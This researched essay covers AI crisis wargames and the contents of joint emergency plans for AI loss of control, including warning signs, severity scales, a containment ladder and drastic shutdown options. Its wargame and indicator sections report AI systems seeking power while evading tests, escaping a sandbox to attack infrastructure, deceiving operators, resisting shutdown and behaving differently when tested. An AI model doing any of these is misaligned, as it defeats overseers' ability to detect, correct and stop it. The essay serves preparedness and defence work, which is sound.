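In the second game, the American companies tested their AI but failed to notice that it was seeking power, because their tests mostly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI would not have engaged in anyway. At another point, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing capacity, which made Taiwan's chip factories even more valuable.

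In the first variant, China accepted a pause partly because the alternative was losing the race to America. In the second, America was ahead and had no such reason to accept. Two games with different players and different dice cannot show what a real pause would require, but they are a reason to ask what the sponsor of any joint plan can offer a rival that does not share the sponsor's fears.

The project makes modest claims for the exercise. In its recruitment post, *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, it reports that players have found the exercise useful for building their own picture of how AI development may go. It hopes that millions of people will eventually play an online version in which language models take the other parts. It presents *AI 2027* itself as a best guess and says it is highly uncertain about it. In these statements, the project does not claim that the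 share of games the AIs win matches their chance of winning in the real world.

In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a player who had tried the AI Futures game and another AI safety game criticised both for the same weakness. The player wanted the simulation to respond accurately to inventive strategies, but felt that its responses depended on what the game master had time to decide on the spot. For instance, if a team announces that it will seize a data centre, the game master has perhaps a minute to settle on the odds, and the rest of the game may depend on that decision. The player also thought that the other game taught about as much in an hour and a half as the AI Futures game did in more than six hours.

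### An accident that might be sabotage

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a shorter simulation, focused on a single confusing event, that the institute ran on April 8, 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Participants first discussed the institute's research on misuse, system failures and cybersecurity. They then played American departments and agencies, including the State Department and the CIA, and foreign powers, including China.

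At the start, participants had only ambiguous intelligence that a frontier AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. They later learned of signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had achieved AGI. They had to judge whether the intelligence was sound, how to contain the problem and what response would be proportionate and legal, all before they could be sure what had happened.

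Foreign interference makes a loss of control much harder to handle. A laboratory that has made a mistake should probably tell other countries quickly, so that they can look for the escaped system. But if a foreign state caused the failure, it would learn from the warning what the laboratory has noticed. Robot Insurgency's players faced a similar conflict between seeking China's help and preparing to fight it. This version instead begins inside one company, which must decide whom to warn before the public knows anything is wrong.

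One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He doubted that anyone could write a plan covering every possible threat, but valued the workshop as a starting point. The institute concluded that current models of crisis response may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI-driven threats.

Those conclusions rest on a single workshop, and the institute's account mostly covers the questions participants faced rather than the choices they made. Huang is probably right that no plan could cover everything, but a joint plan would help a great deal even if it settled only who calls whom in the first hour after an accident or sabotage.

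### Why rivals might sit at the same table

Participants in the Washington workshop played China, but in principle Chinese experts could play it themselves. An early argument for exercises between competitors came from a workshop held by OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) sets out the workshop's ideas. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, as well as academics and security researchers.

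A confidence-building measure is a step that makes one party's behaviour easier for another to understand, so that neither starts a conflict by mistake. The idea became popular during the Cold War, when rivals set up direct telephone lines for nuclear crises and invited each other's observers to military exercises that might otherwise have looked like preparations for an attack. The workshop's participants proposed equivalents for AI, including hotlines, shared incident reports, joint model testing and joint tabletop exercises.

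Misperception has played a part in many wars and near-wars. States do not know each other's abilities or intentions, and a surprising AI failure would give them more to misread. Treaties could help, but governments dislike agreements that expose their capabilities and are even less willing to limit those capabilities without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same. Confidence-building measures require less of governments because they are often voluntary, they can start small, and the parties can change or abandon them if they go badly.

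Shoker and colleagues point out that research that makes a model safer is partly separate from research that makes it more capable, so competing AI companies can cooperate on safety while keeping their capabilities research to themselves. In an exercise, two companies could use an invented model to rehearse what to do if a model escaped, without revealing how either of them trains its own.

The same reasoning applies to unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese. Diplomats call a meeting *track 2* if it includes only people outside government, such as academics and retired officials, and *track 1.5* if serving officials also attend in a private capacity. The Venice meeting of AI scientists was an unofficial meeting of this general kind, and it produced a text on emergencies. In an exercise, the same people would have to use such a text under time pressure and with incomplete information.

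Including Chinese participants would also correct a weakness of games in which Americans play every role. If the person playing China assumes that Beijing would conceal an accident, the game will seem to confirm that assumption. A Chinese participant might know that officials would want to report the accident but could not until a particular ministry agreed, which would require a different solution from deliberate concealment.

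A retired general who takes part cannot commit a government and may stick closely to its public position. Players may reveal how their country would behave in an emergency if they play honestly, but playing dishonestly will teach the other side the wrong lesson. Having players represent invented countries reduces the risk a little, because they can explore an embarrassing choice without attributing it to their own leaders.

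### A worked example with two states and two companies

Such an exercise could be based on the fictional attack on water and power plants. In this version, Company A's agent really has escaped from its test environment. It has reached rented servers that Company B owns in Country B, and is attacking the plants from there without orders from any state.

Twelve players form four teams of three. Each team receives a sheet that the other teams never see and has at least one reason to keep part of it secret.

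| Team | Roles | What it privately knows | Why it might hide this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | Leader, foreign minister, intelligence chief | Its forces did not attack; its spies have secret access to some of Company B's servers | Sharing evidence from the servers would expose the spies |
| Government B | Leader, foreign minister, military chief | Its forces did not attack; its military uses machines in the same data centre | Inspectors might find the military's machines |
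| Company A | Chief executive, security engineer, lawyer | An agent sent data out of a test two days ago; a stop command exists but nobody has tried it outside the laboratory | Lawsuits, and the loss of its customers |
| Company B | Chief executive, data-centre manager, lawyer | A customer's machines have been behaving strangely for a day | The government might seize the data centre |

The exercise has three 40-minute turns, each covering six hours of the crisis. This is much faster than Intelligence Rising because the exercise tests an emergency plan rather than a long competition. Teams sit in separate rooms and communicate in writing through a facilitator, who delays each message by the time it would realistically take to reach someone with authority.

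At the start of each turn the facilitators introduce an event:

1. *The plants fail.* Government A sees commands coming from Country B. Government B receives an analysis suggesting that the code came from Company A's model. Each government must decide whether to call the other, and Company A must decide whether to tell anyone about its agent.
2. *A newspaper reports the escape.* An anonymous employee claims that Company A has lost control of an agent. If the company has already told its government, the two can confirm the story at once. If it has kept quiet, Government B will have good reason to suspect a cover story.
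3. *The attack reaches a hospital network, and Company A offers its stop command.* The command will work only if Company B runs it on its own servers. Government B has to decide whether to let a rival's code into a data centre that its military uses.

The third event directly tests coordinated action. Government B could switch off the whole data centre, which would stop the agent there but also cut off its own military and thousands of customers. Or it could ask to inspect the command first, which would take several hours. A good plan might have settled this beforehand, for example by naming a laboratory that both governments trust to check the code.

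The organisers would record how long Company A took to tell anyone outside the company, when the two governments first exchanged useful facts, and which steps either government took before knowing the cause. They would also note whether the governments' measures interfered with each other.

Belief is harder to observe, so after every turn each player privately writes down how likely each explanation seems and why. Suppose Government B's players begin with an average of 60% for an attack by A's military, 25% for criminals or another state, and 15% for an escaped agent. Government A then truthfully tells them that an agent escaped, but their average for that explanation rises only to 20%. Their written reasons might show what the message lacked, such as records that B could check for itself.

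Running only one version of the exercise would reward teams for believing whatever they hear. So in some sessions, Government B's military should be guilty, or a thief should have stolen the model. The plan works only if teams come to trust true explanations more than false ones.

The organisers could also test a particular measure by giving half the groups a crisis line that both governments have practised using and leaving the other half to improvise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe an established type of policy game that varies the conditions in this way to see how they affect decisions. Such a test needs many sessions. Suppose, for example, that Government B retaliates in six out of ten sessions without the line and three out of ten with it. If the line made no difference, and Government B would have retaliated in the same nine sessions either way, chance would still produce a gap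 at least this large in the line's favour almost one time in five.

Those twenty sessions would need 240 players, and the 43 games of Intelligence Rising took nearly four years. In the first few sessions, players' written explanations of why they disbelieved a true message would probably be more useful than a count of how often they retaliated.

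## Do exercises predict or improve the response to a real crisis?

People may commission an exercise to predict how officials would behave in an emergency, to find gaps in a plan, or to make the players better at handling a real one. Each of these uses needs separate evidence that it works. For example, a fire drill can reveal a locked exit without predicting who would panic, and it improves safety only if someone then unlocks the exit.

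### Predicting what people would do

Most games have too few runs to support a prediction. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a back channel to China, but that would happen one time in sixteen even if only half of all such groups would want one. Rare reactions are a bigger problem. If one group in ten would order a strike on a foreign data centre, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of four groups would do so, yet the single group handling a real crisis might.

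RAND's games also drew many players who already took an interest in AI, so they were not a random sample of officials. A cabinet that had never considered an escaped AI agent might lose a day arguing about whether one could exist.

The designers' choices also affect what players do. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-way conflict between realism, usefulness for analysis and keeping players engaged. A simple game makes it easier to see what caused a decision, but it may leave out what would drive that decision in a real crisis. Players can also read meaning into small details. In SIGNAL, a game about nuclear escalation, they treated the large country at the top of an invented map as Russia, although nothing on the board identified it.

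Some exercise designers also want to warn people about a danger. A scenario in which players discover that a rogue AI caused the crisis cannot show how likely a rogue AI is, and players who guess what worries the designers may act the way they think the designers expect.

Finally, players do not live with the effects of their decisions, such as cutting off a city's power. Reddie and colleagues argue that consequences in a game matter only as much as players care about the outcome, and that bored players may decide almost at random. It is unclear which way this biases the results, because people with nothing to lose might be quicker to attack a rival but also quicker to trust one.

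Defenders of these games reply that they were never meant as forecasts. Natalia Zwarts and Ondrej Palicka of RAND Europe write in The Conversation that simulations "would not predict the future" but would reveal how people might behave under stress. This is a fair defence of an exploratory game, because one run is enough to show that a reaction is possible, and a planner can prepare for it without knowing how common it is.

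However, the reply does not cover everything people conclude from games. Zwarts and Palicka describe a RAND Europe game about AI in health care in which players usually agreed within minutes, and they say the results showed regulation must adapt to emerging risks. The agreement shows what those players preferred, but a game without real patients cannot show whether adaptable regulation works better.

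### Language models as players

Language models could end the shortage of exercise runs if they played as people do. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) describe Snow Globe, software they built in which models can act as players and umpire. It finished one test case, a tabletop exercise about an AI incident, in under a minute, while a small group of people takes twenty minutes or more.

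*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison between AI models and experts. In its game, 48 teams, made up of 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia, advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models played the same game separately, with 80 simulated games for each version of the set-up.

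The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them at rates that did not differ significantly from the human teams' rates. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models were no closer to the experts. Some of these rates may still have differed from the human teams' rates, because a comparison with only 48 human teams can miss a real difference.

The models were worst at reproducing the differences between people. When Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, the models' choices did not change significantly. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, a "farcical harmony" that persisted even when the instructions stressed discussion. This would be a serious defect in a rehearsal between rivals, because much of its value is in showing which participants refuse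 to believe each other.

Hogan and Brennen got a different result in a game where two invented countries both wanted a disputed province and each leader was a hawk or a dove. War broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 with a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 with two hawks. They present this as evidence that personality can matter in a simulated game. But the doves were told to avoid war at all costs, and the hawks were allowed to start one. The result therefore shows that models follow a stated goal, but it doesn't show that they can imitate a cautious general. Hogan and Brennen also warn against putting much trust in the raw probabilities.

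In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, on four simulations that American university students had played. Three were about international tensions and one was about a wildfire. In each round, each student group chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round. In the second round, which only the three international simulations had, agreement fell to 16% to 33%.

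A player choosing at random from three to six options would match the students between a sixth and a third of the time, so by the second round the models were doing roughly as well as chance. The human baseline may be part of the problem. The 63 human decisions in the first round cover 22 roles with three choices each, so there was only about one student group per role. These data don't show how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first.

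Games played only by AI models have produced alarming results, but these depend heavily on the rules. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which models ran eight nations through a 14-day crisis, with 27 actions to choose from, and every model escalated at first. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more recent models play 21 nuclear crises against each other, and none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. But adding a deadline reversed the models' ranking, so results from one kind of game were a poor guide to the other. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game and won 75% of those with a time limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games and only a third of the others.

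A group of language models can match the overall behaviour of a group of people even when the individual models do not behave like individual people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found this with nine models playing repeated games in which each player could cooperate with its neighbours or exploit them. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) argues for using models in research on conflict, but says they cannot replace experiments with people, surveys of experts or the study of history.

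AI models are probably most useful for testing an exercise before people play it. An organiser could run a draft scenario a hundred times overnight to find confusing briefings or options that end the game immediately. How often a simulated government retaliates in those runs would mostly reflect the model and the rules, not how a real government would behave.

### Finding gaps, and closing them

Exercises have a better record of finding gaps. Britain tested its readiness for a pandemic in Exercises Cygnet and Cygnus in 2016 and Exercise Iris in 2018. *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime* recounts that the reports from these exercises identified gaps in preparations. COVID-19 reached the country little more than three years after Cygnus, so officials had a warning and some time to act on it.

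Two American exercises came even closer to the disasters that followed. In 2004, officials rehearsed for a fictional Hurricane Pam that flooded New Orleans, about a year before Hurricane Katrina did. In 2019, a federal exercise called Crimson Contagion simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China. Rehearsing nearly the right scenario did not guarantee a good response, since few people regard the American response to either Katrina or COVID-19 as a success. The exercises may still have been useful, because the response might have been worse without them, and a year or less is little time to fix the problems a large exercise reveals.

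The same pattern appears across many countries. *Simulation exercises and after action reviews* compares exercise reports and reviews of real emergencies from 2016 to 2019 with what happened in the COVID-19 pandemic. The earlier documents reported poor engagement with communities, trouble with unified command, and inadequate infection-control practices and supplies, all of which were major problems again in 2020. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* concludes that a tabletop is effective only if, among other things, somebody carries out its recommendations. Nobody has fully explained why governments so often fail to do this. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*, a research agenda on global catastrophic risks, includes whether and how officials followed up on pandemic exercises among its open questions.

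The same agenda suggests that rehearsals may have narrowed what officials expected. Most exercises before 2020 concerned influenza, so decision-makers may have been slower to recognise a pandemic caused by a different kind of virus. AI exercises could have the same effect. An official who has rehearsed three times for an AI escaping from an American laboratory may be slow to suspect an open-weight model that a criminal group has modified.

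Discussion also tends to miss some kinds of gaps. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, a report on exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, participants gave their lowest ratings to the exercises' ability to identify key gaps. The report also cites researchers who doubt whether exercises adequately expose operational and logistical problems. The Robot Insurgency players noticed that nobody had a list of vulnerable power stations. If there had been a list but half its telephone numbers were wrong, they would have been unlikely to notice without ringing the numbers.

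### Whether practice improves performance

Most evaluations ask participants for their opinion of the exercise. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that, after a pandemic tabletop exercise that four countries used, more than 85% of participants in Mongolia and the Cook Islands agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. They may have been right, but people tend to rate an exercise as useful when they have just spent a day on it and it seemed worthwhile.

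Systematic reviews, which gather and assess the published studies on a question, repeatedly find this kind of evidence. Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, examined 29 studies, in which the most common measures were questionnaires, debriefings and exams after the exercise. They call exercises an excellent tool for improving disaster response, but they also ask for more rigorous evaluation, which weakens that claim.

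Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, looked for evidence on how to design exercises well and found 15 suitable studies. Ten of them described a single exercise. In several of these, the lessons were the reflections of the people who had designed the exercise, who were well informed but not impartial. Only six of the 15 studies reported enough to meet more than half of the quality criteria. Chambers and colleagues call the effect of exercises on real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research". Hospital exercises for disasters involving children are no better understood. Baxter, Ahmed and Lee (2026), in *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents*, found 17 observational studies and could not combine their numbers into an overall estimate.

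In an earlier scoping review, Skryabina and colleagues found that, in the short term, exercises seem to help participants feel better prepared and understand their own and their partners' roles, and to help organisations find weaknesses in their plans. They found it unclear whether the participants' gains last or lead to a better response.

A few studies have looked at real emergencies. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* examines how earlier exercises affected British health workers' response to a mass-casualty terrorist attack. It combines statistical analysis with 21 interviews and is, by its own account, the first study of its kind in the country. The findings favour regular practice, particularly exercises in which staff carry out their tasks instead of only discussing them, whereas most AI exercises so far have been discussions.

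The 2009 influenza pandemic is the most relevant case for a joint plan. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that countries that had taken part in regional exercises together credited the exercises with improving their response. These countries had worked across borders, as the parties to an AI plan would have to. However, they judged their own performance, and governments that join regional exercises may already cooperate unusually well.

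Organisers can measure how teams perform in an exercise instead of relying on opinions. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 teams of students who handled simulated cyberattacks in roughly 90-minute sessions. Software recorded every email and action, along with whether each team completed up to 18 key tasks, such as blocking a suspicious internet address. A statistical model then used the wording of the emails and the record of actions to predict which tasks were completed. Given one completed task and one failed task, it rated the completed one as more likely to succeed about 80% of the time. This measures performance only inside an exercise, but it is much better than asking teams whether they feel confident. An AI exercise could easily keep the same sort of log.

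### When a rehearsal looks like the real thing

An exercise can also cause the kind of crisis it is meant to prepare for. On November 9, 1979, American air-defence aircraft took off in response to a false warning of a missile attack. Someone had mistakenly sent a recorded attack scenario beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* reports that built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. Commanders recalled the aircraft, none of which carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert.

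An AI exercise needs convincing forgeries, such as logs of an escaping agent or an urgent message from a rival's ministry. These could leak into real systems in the same way, and AI assistants might make the error harder to spot. An article in Eurasia Review describes a scenario in which one assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing as background for an urgent recommendation. If the exercise label is lost, an officer sees three reports that agree and may not realise that they all come from the same fictional event. The article proposes labels that survive copying and exercise passwords that expire. It also suggests removing a label to see whether anyone notices.

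Even if no participant mistakes an exercise for a real crisis, a rival watching from outside might. During Able Archer 83, a NATO command exercise in 1983, Soviet forces took unusual steps to raise their readiness. A later American intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared that the exercise hid preparations for a real attack, though it was uncertain how deep the fear went. Soviet observers had only outward signs from which to judge whether the war was fictional. Historians still dispute how close the episode came to war, and the dispute is hard to settle because the answer depends on what a small number of secretive people believed.

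A closed discussion among a dozen people produces few such signs. The danger grows when governments practise with real equipment, for example by disconnecting data centres or moving troops to guard chip factories. Warning the rival beforehand should help, although a government that already suspects a trick may see the warning as part of it. Published results carry a smaller risk. In RAND's Cyber Surprise games, American players argued for sabotaging a Chinese AI system, and a reader in Beijing might reasonably wonder whether this reflected real US plans.

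### How an AI exercise could show an effect

To show that an exercise improves performance, its organisers would need to measure how people perform before any training. In the fictional case of the failing power plants, a useful measure would be the delay between the engineer noticing the agent's behaviour and the company telling its government.

Suppose twelve incident teams from several companies face a scenario and take an average of ten hours to report, as timed by the facilitator. The organisers then choose six teams at random to practise. Three months later, all twelve face a new scenario. The practised teams now average four hours. The others average eight, perhaps because everyone has read about a real incident in the meantime. The difference between the groups suggests that practice saved four hours. Without the comparison group, the organisers would have estimated six, because they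 would have included the two-hour improvement that occurred without practice.

Twelve teams would still give only a rough answer, so the organisers would need to repeat the test with other people and other causes. In some runs nothing should be wrong, because otherwise a team could score well by reporting everything immediately, and the government would soon learn to ignore its calls.

The problems exposed by the first test need to be fixed before the second. A recommendation to "clarify responsibilities" doesn't assign the work to anyone. If the delay arose because the engineer could not release the records without a lawyer's approval, a named lawyer should write a standing authorisation by a fixed date. A joint plan needs a person responsible on each side, because no official in Country A can give orders in Country B. Each side also needs a way to show the other that it has done the work,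 such as sharing the finished procedures with sensitive details removed.

The retest should come after people have forgotten some of what they learned and a few have changed jobs. It should include at least one unannounced check, such as a 3 a.m. call to the duty officer. Real incidents could provide a harder test if companies record when staff first noticed a problem and whom they told, so that evaluators can compare teams that had practised with teams that had not. This comparison could overstate the benefit of practice, because a company that rehearses often is probably better run in other ways.

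## What does a plan for the worst case contain?

Researchers have published several outlines for a joint plan, most of which borrow from older kinds of emergency. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) follows the order of American cybersecurity guidance: detect the incident, verify it, contain it, remove the threat and recover. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) starts from China's Emergency Response Law, whose four phases are prevention and preparation, watching for early signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding.

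Other proposals concentrate on part of this sequence. Somani and colleagues at RAND Europe cover detection, escalation and containment. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, sets out warning signs. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, defines degrees of loss of control and suggests limits on what AI systems can access.

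All of the proposals leave gaps. Gruetzemacher omits detection, verification and international coordination, and admits that these omissions are serious. Zhang and colleagues say they care more about fire-resistant building codes than about fire escapes. The proposals also draw on each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

### Warning signs

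Intelligence agencies use a method called indications and warning to detect a coming attack, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply it to AI. An *indicator* is a behaviour that would suggest people are losing control of an AI system, and an *indication* is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. They list seven indicators. A system might secretly pursue its own aims while appearing obedient, manipulate vulnerable people, deceive its operators, resist shutdown, or obtain access and human help without permission. It might also competently pursue the wrong goal in a situation its training did not cover, or its behaviour might slowly drift during use.

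They report that all seven signs have already appeared, in experiments and in products. A plan that declared an emergency at the first sign would already have been triggered, so triggers must depend on how common the signs are and how much harm they do. Their scale runs from Level 0, with no signs, to Level 5, where controls have failed and correction does not work. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research, Level 2 isolated cases in products, and Level 3 consistent patterns across products. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, several signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

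Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs or on which capabilities could lead to loss of control. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and they want researchers to develop standard tests. Tests may still miss something, because a model can behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

Zhang and colleagues propose looking for danger before a model causes harm. Developers would name dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, test for them at set intervals, and add safeguards whenever a model reached a threshold. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Companies that rent out computing power would also watch their machines for signs that a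 rogue model was copying itself.

Stix and colleagues think the capabilities and tendencies behind loss of control are too poorly understood to rely on, so they ask where an AI system works, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. The manager of a power station can answer these questions without knowing whether the model is deceptive. If an agent only has to read temperature records, for example, the manager can refuse it access to the valves. This is probably the easiest part of a plan to start on, although a government may not want to tell a rival at which of its power stations AI agents can operate valves.

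### Judging severity

When officials receive a warning, they need to know how much disruption it justifies. The published scales measure different things, as the fictional attack on water and power plants illustrates.

On Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' scale, the agent's unauthorised data transfer during a test would be a Level 1 sign. The failing plants would point to Level 4, because the harm is measurable. But the scale is meant for monitoring the general danger from AI, and it offers limited help with a particular incident.

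Stix and colleagues classify an event by its severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to stop). A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain. *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be. A deviation becomes a bounded event when its economic damage reaches the level at which American agencies treat an event as national. Stix and colleagues hope that clearer categories will prevent false alarms, which could make people sceptical of the whole danger. The fictional attack would probably turn out to be bounded, but in the first hours nobody could know how much damage it would do.

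Gruetzemacher sorts measures into three classes by how much disruption they cause, which is more useful to someone who has to act. Class 0 measures affect at most a single facility. Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, such as cloud computing or networks. Class 2 measures are emergency shutdowns of infrastructure that whole populations depend on, including power.

He suggests that a class of measures becomes justified when the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what the measures would cause. Taken literally, this rule would make governments act too late. Suppose an attack does $1 billion of damage on its first day, the daily damage then doubles each day, and a network shutdown would end the attack at a cost of $10 billion. The total damage is $7 billion after three days and $15 billion after four. A government that waits for the damage to pass $10 billion acts after the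 fourth day and loses $25 billion in all, including the shutdown, whereas acting after the first day would have cost $11 billion.

A better rule would compare the cost of a measure with the damage it could still prevent. Gruetzemacher comes closer to this for Class 2, where he weighs the cost of a shutdown against the threat. Such a rule is hard to apply because nobody knows on the first day that the damage will double.

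Guidelines that a Chinese national standards committee issued in September 2025 sort security incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for a catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. They point out that this is consistent with the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters and with the definition of catastrophic risk in a Californian law. It may therefore be a good starting point for a scale that China and the United States could share.

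### Who hears about it, and who may act

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what safeguards the United States would need if its government took over the development of AGI. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that has carried critical intelligence to the president and other senior officials since 1959. In its first year, the time such intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to an account from 1979, any official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could send it on, and the agency made sure it reached everyone who needed it.

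She also wants developers to report a capability well before it becomes dangerous enough to justify a pause, so that leaders have time to think. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider making reporting compulsory, as some laws already do, and that they protect AI company employees who disclose a danger. A joint plan also needs a contact abroad who will respond when called.

A government that is warned in time may still lack the power to act. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets an American president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and control the distribution of essential materials and services. Lawyers disagree about how far these powers extend, a question that would be better settled before a crisis. Within the government project, she would let technical staff as well as leaders start an emergency pause.

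China's general emergency law assigns responsibilities and lets officials mobilise resources quickly, but Zhang and colleagues note that catastrophic risks from AI have so far appeared mainly in non-binding documents. Officials can still move fast where they have direct control. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread rapidly in early 2026, Chinese regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies because of data security concerns.

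Some measures could take effect without anyone's approval at the time. Gruetzemacher distinguishes *circuit breakers*, which act automatically, from *escalatory measures*, which officials order one at a time. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading after a sharp fall in prices, and nuclear reactors have automatic shutdowns. He recommends circuit breakers for accidents, such as AI agents reacting to each other too quickly for people to intervene, because separating the systems should end the trouble. An AI that works against its operators would adapt, so officials should escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

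To choose correctly, officials must know which kind of incident they face, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he has not worked out how they would tell. He argues that companies and governments could install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty. The practical disruption would depend on how often the breakers tripped by mistake. If 500 data centres each had a switch with a one-in-a-thousand chance of tripping by mistake on any given day, one would shut down needlessly every two days on average. Because of this risk, he generally opposes automatic switches for the most drastic measures.

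### The containment ladder

Containment escalates in steps, each reaching more machines and harming more bystanders than the last. Nobody has timed most of these steps in a real AI emergency, so the speeds below are rough guesses for a country that has prepared.

| Step | Who can order it | How fast it works | What it costs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one model | Its developer | Minutes | Customers lose the service | Copies that the developer does not run |
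| Isolate one data centre | Its owner, or a government with emergency powers | About an hour, if staff are ready | Every customer there loses service | The system is already running elsewhere |
| Shut down computing across a region | Several cloud companies, probably under government orders | Hours to days | Hospitals, banks and shops lose the systems they rely on | Machines abroad or outside the large companies |
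| Restrict networks | Network operators, under orders from each government concerned | Hours within one country, much longer across many | Payments, deliveries and the responders' own communications | Alternative routes, and countries that refuse |
| Cut power and stop production | A country's highest political authority | Hours | Deaths from the loss of medical care, water and food | Sites with their own power, and leaders who hesitate too long |

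Companies already use the lowest step for minor problems. In February 2024, for example, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. Zhang and colleagues propose the same measure for emergencies, and also want compute providers to deny a rogue model the machines it needs. They suggest vetting outside experts in advance so that a company in trouble can call on them immediately. Somani and colleagues want developers to prepare quick, flexible containment measures, because ordinary cybersecurity tools such as firewalls may not be enough.

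The ladder has a gap near the bottom. Gruetzemacher points out that an AI system that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to have stopped at two or three. If isolating a single building fails, officials may therefore have to go straight to shutting down a large part of the country's computing. A plan based on gradual escalation would leave them unprepared for that decision.

He also includes robots and other autonomous machines among the things a government might disable. The players in Smith and colleagues' Robot Insurgency games doubted that the United States could do this on a wide scale. The rest of the ladder has a similar weakness, because officials can have the legal power to disconnect something without knowing where it is or who has the key.

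### What the United States could do alone

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines a more desperate situation, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. He asks what the United States could do by itself at short notice and assesses three options.

One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, creating an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics on the ground. Ordinary buildings weaken such a pulse, and nobody can know how much equipment would fail without trying it. Vermeer estimates that exposing a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. The detonations would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. The pulse could also destroy power grids that people would need to keep fighting the AI.

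Shutting down the internet would be less violent but very hard to do alone. Most of the companies that run its backbone are probably outside the United States. The directory that matches website names to numerical addresses is a more practical target because it depends on only 12 organisations, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But most lookups would keep working for about a day, and Vermeer doubts that losing the directory would stop a very capable AI. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,500 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and some key cables might disrupt most traffic, but some would always get through. Any of these methods could at best hold the AI in place, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

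The remaining option is to release another AI program, either to hunt the rogue system or to use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer thinks this is somewhat more likely to work, but the idea is highly speculative, and a program strong enough to succeed might also escape control. Because such tools do not cut off an AI's infrastructure immediately, Gruetzemacher would save them for removing an AI that other measures had already contained.

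Vermeer concludes that none of these options is reliable and that preventing such a crisis is paramount. However, he deliberately excluded local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his pessimism applies to the most drastic measures and is little guide to how well local ones would work. He also excluded anything that would require long negotiations during the crisis. If the United States cannot solve the problem alone, it will depend on many local actions by other governments and companies, and he argues that they could coordinate these quickly only if they had planned them beforehand.

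### Keeping people alive during a shutdown

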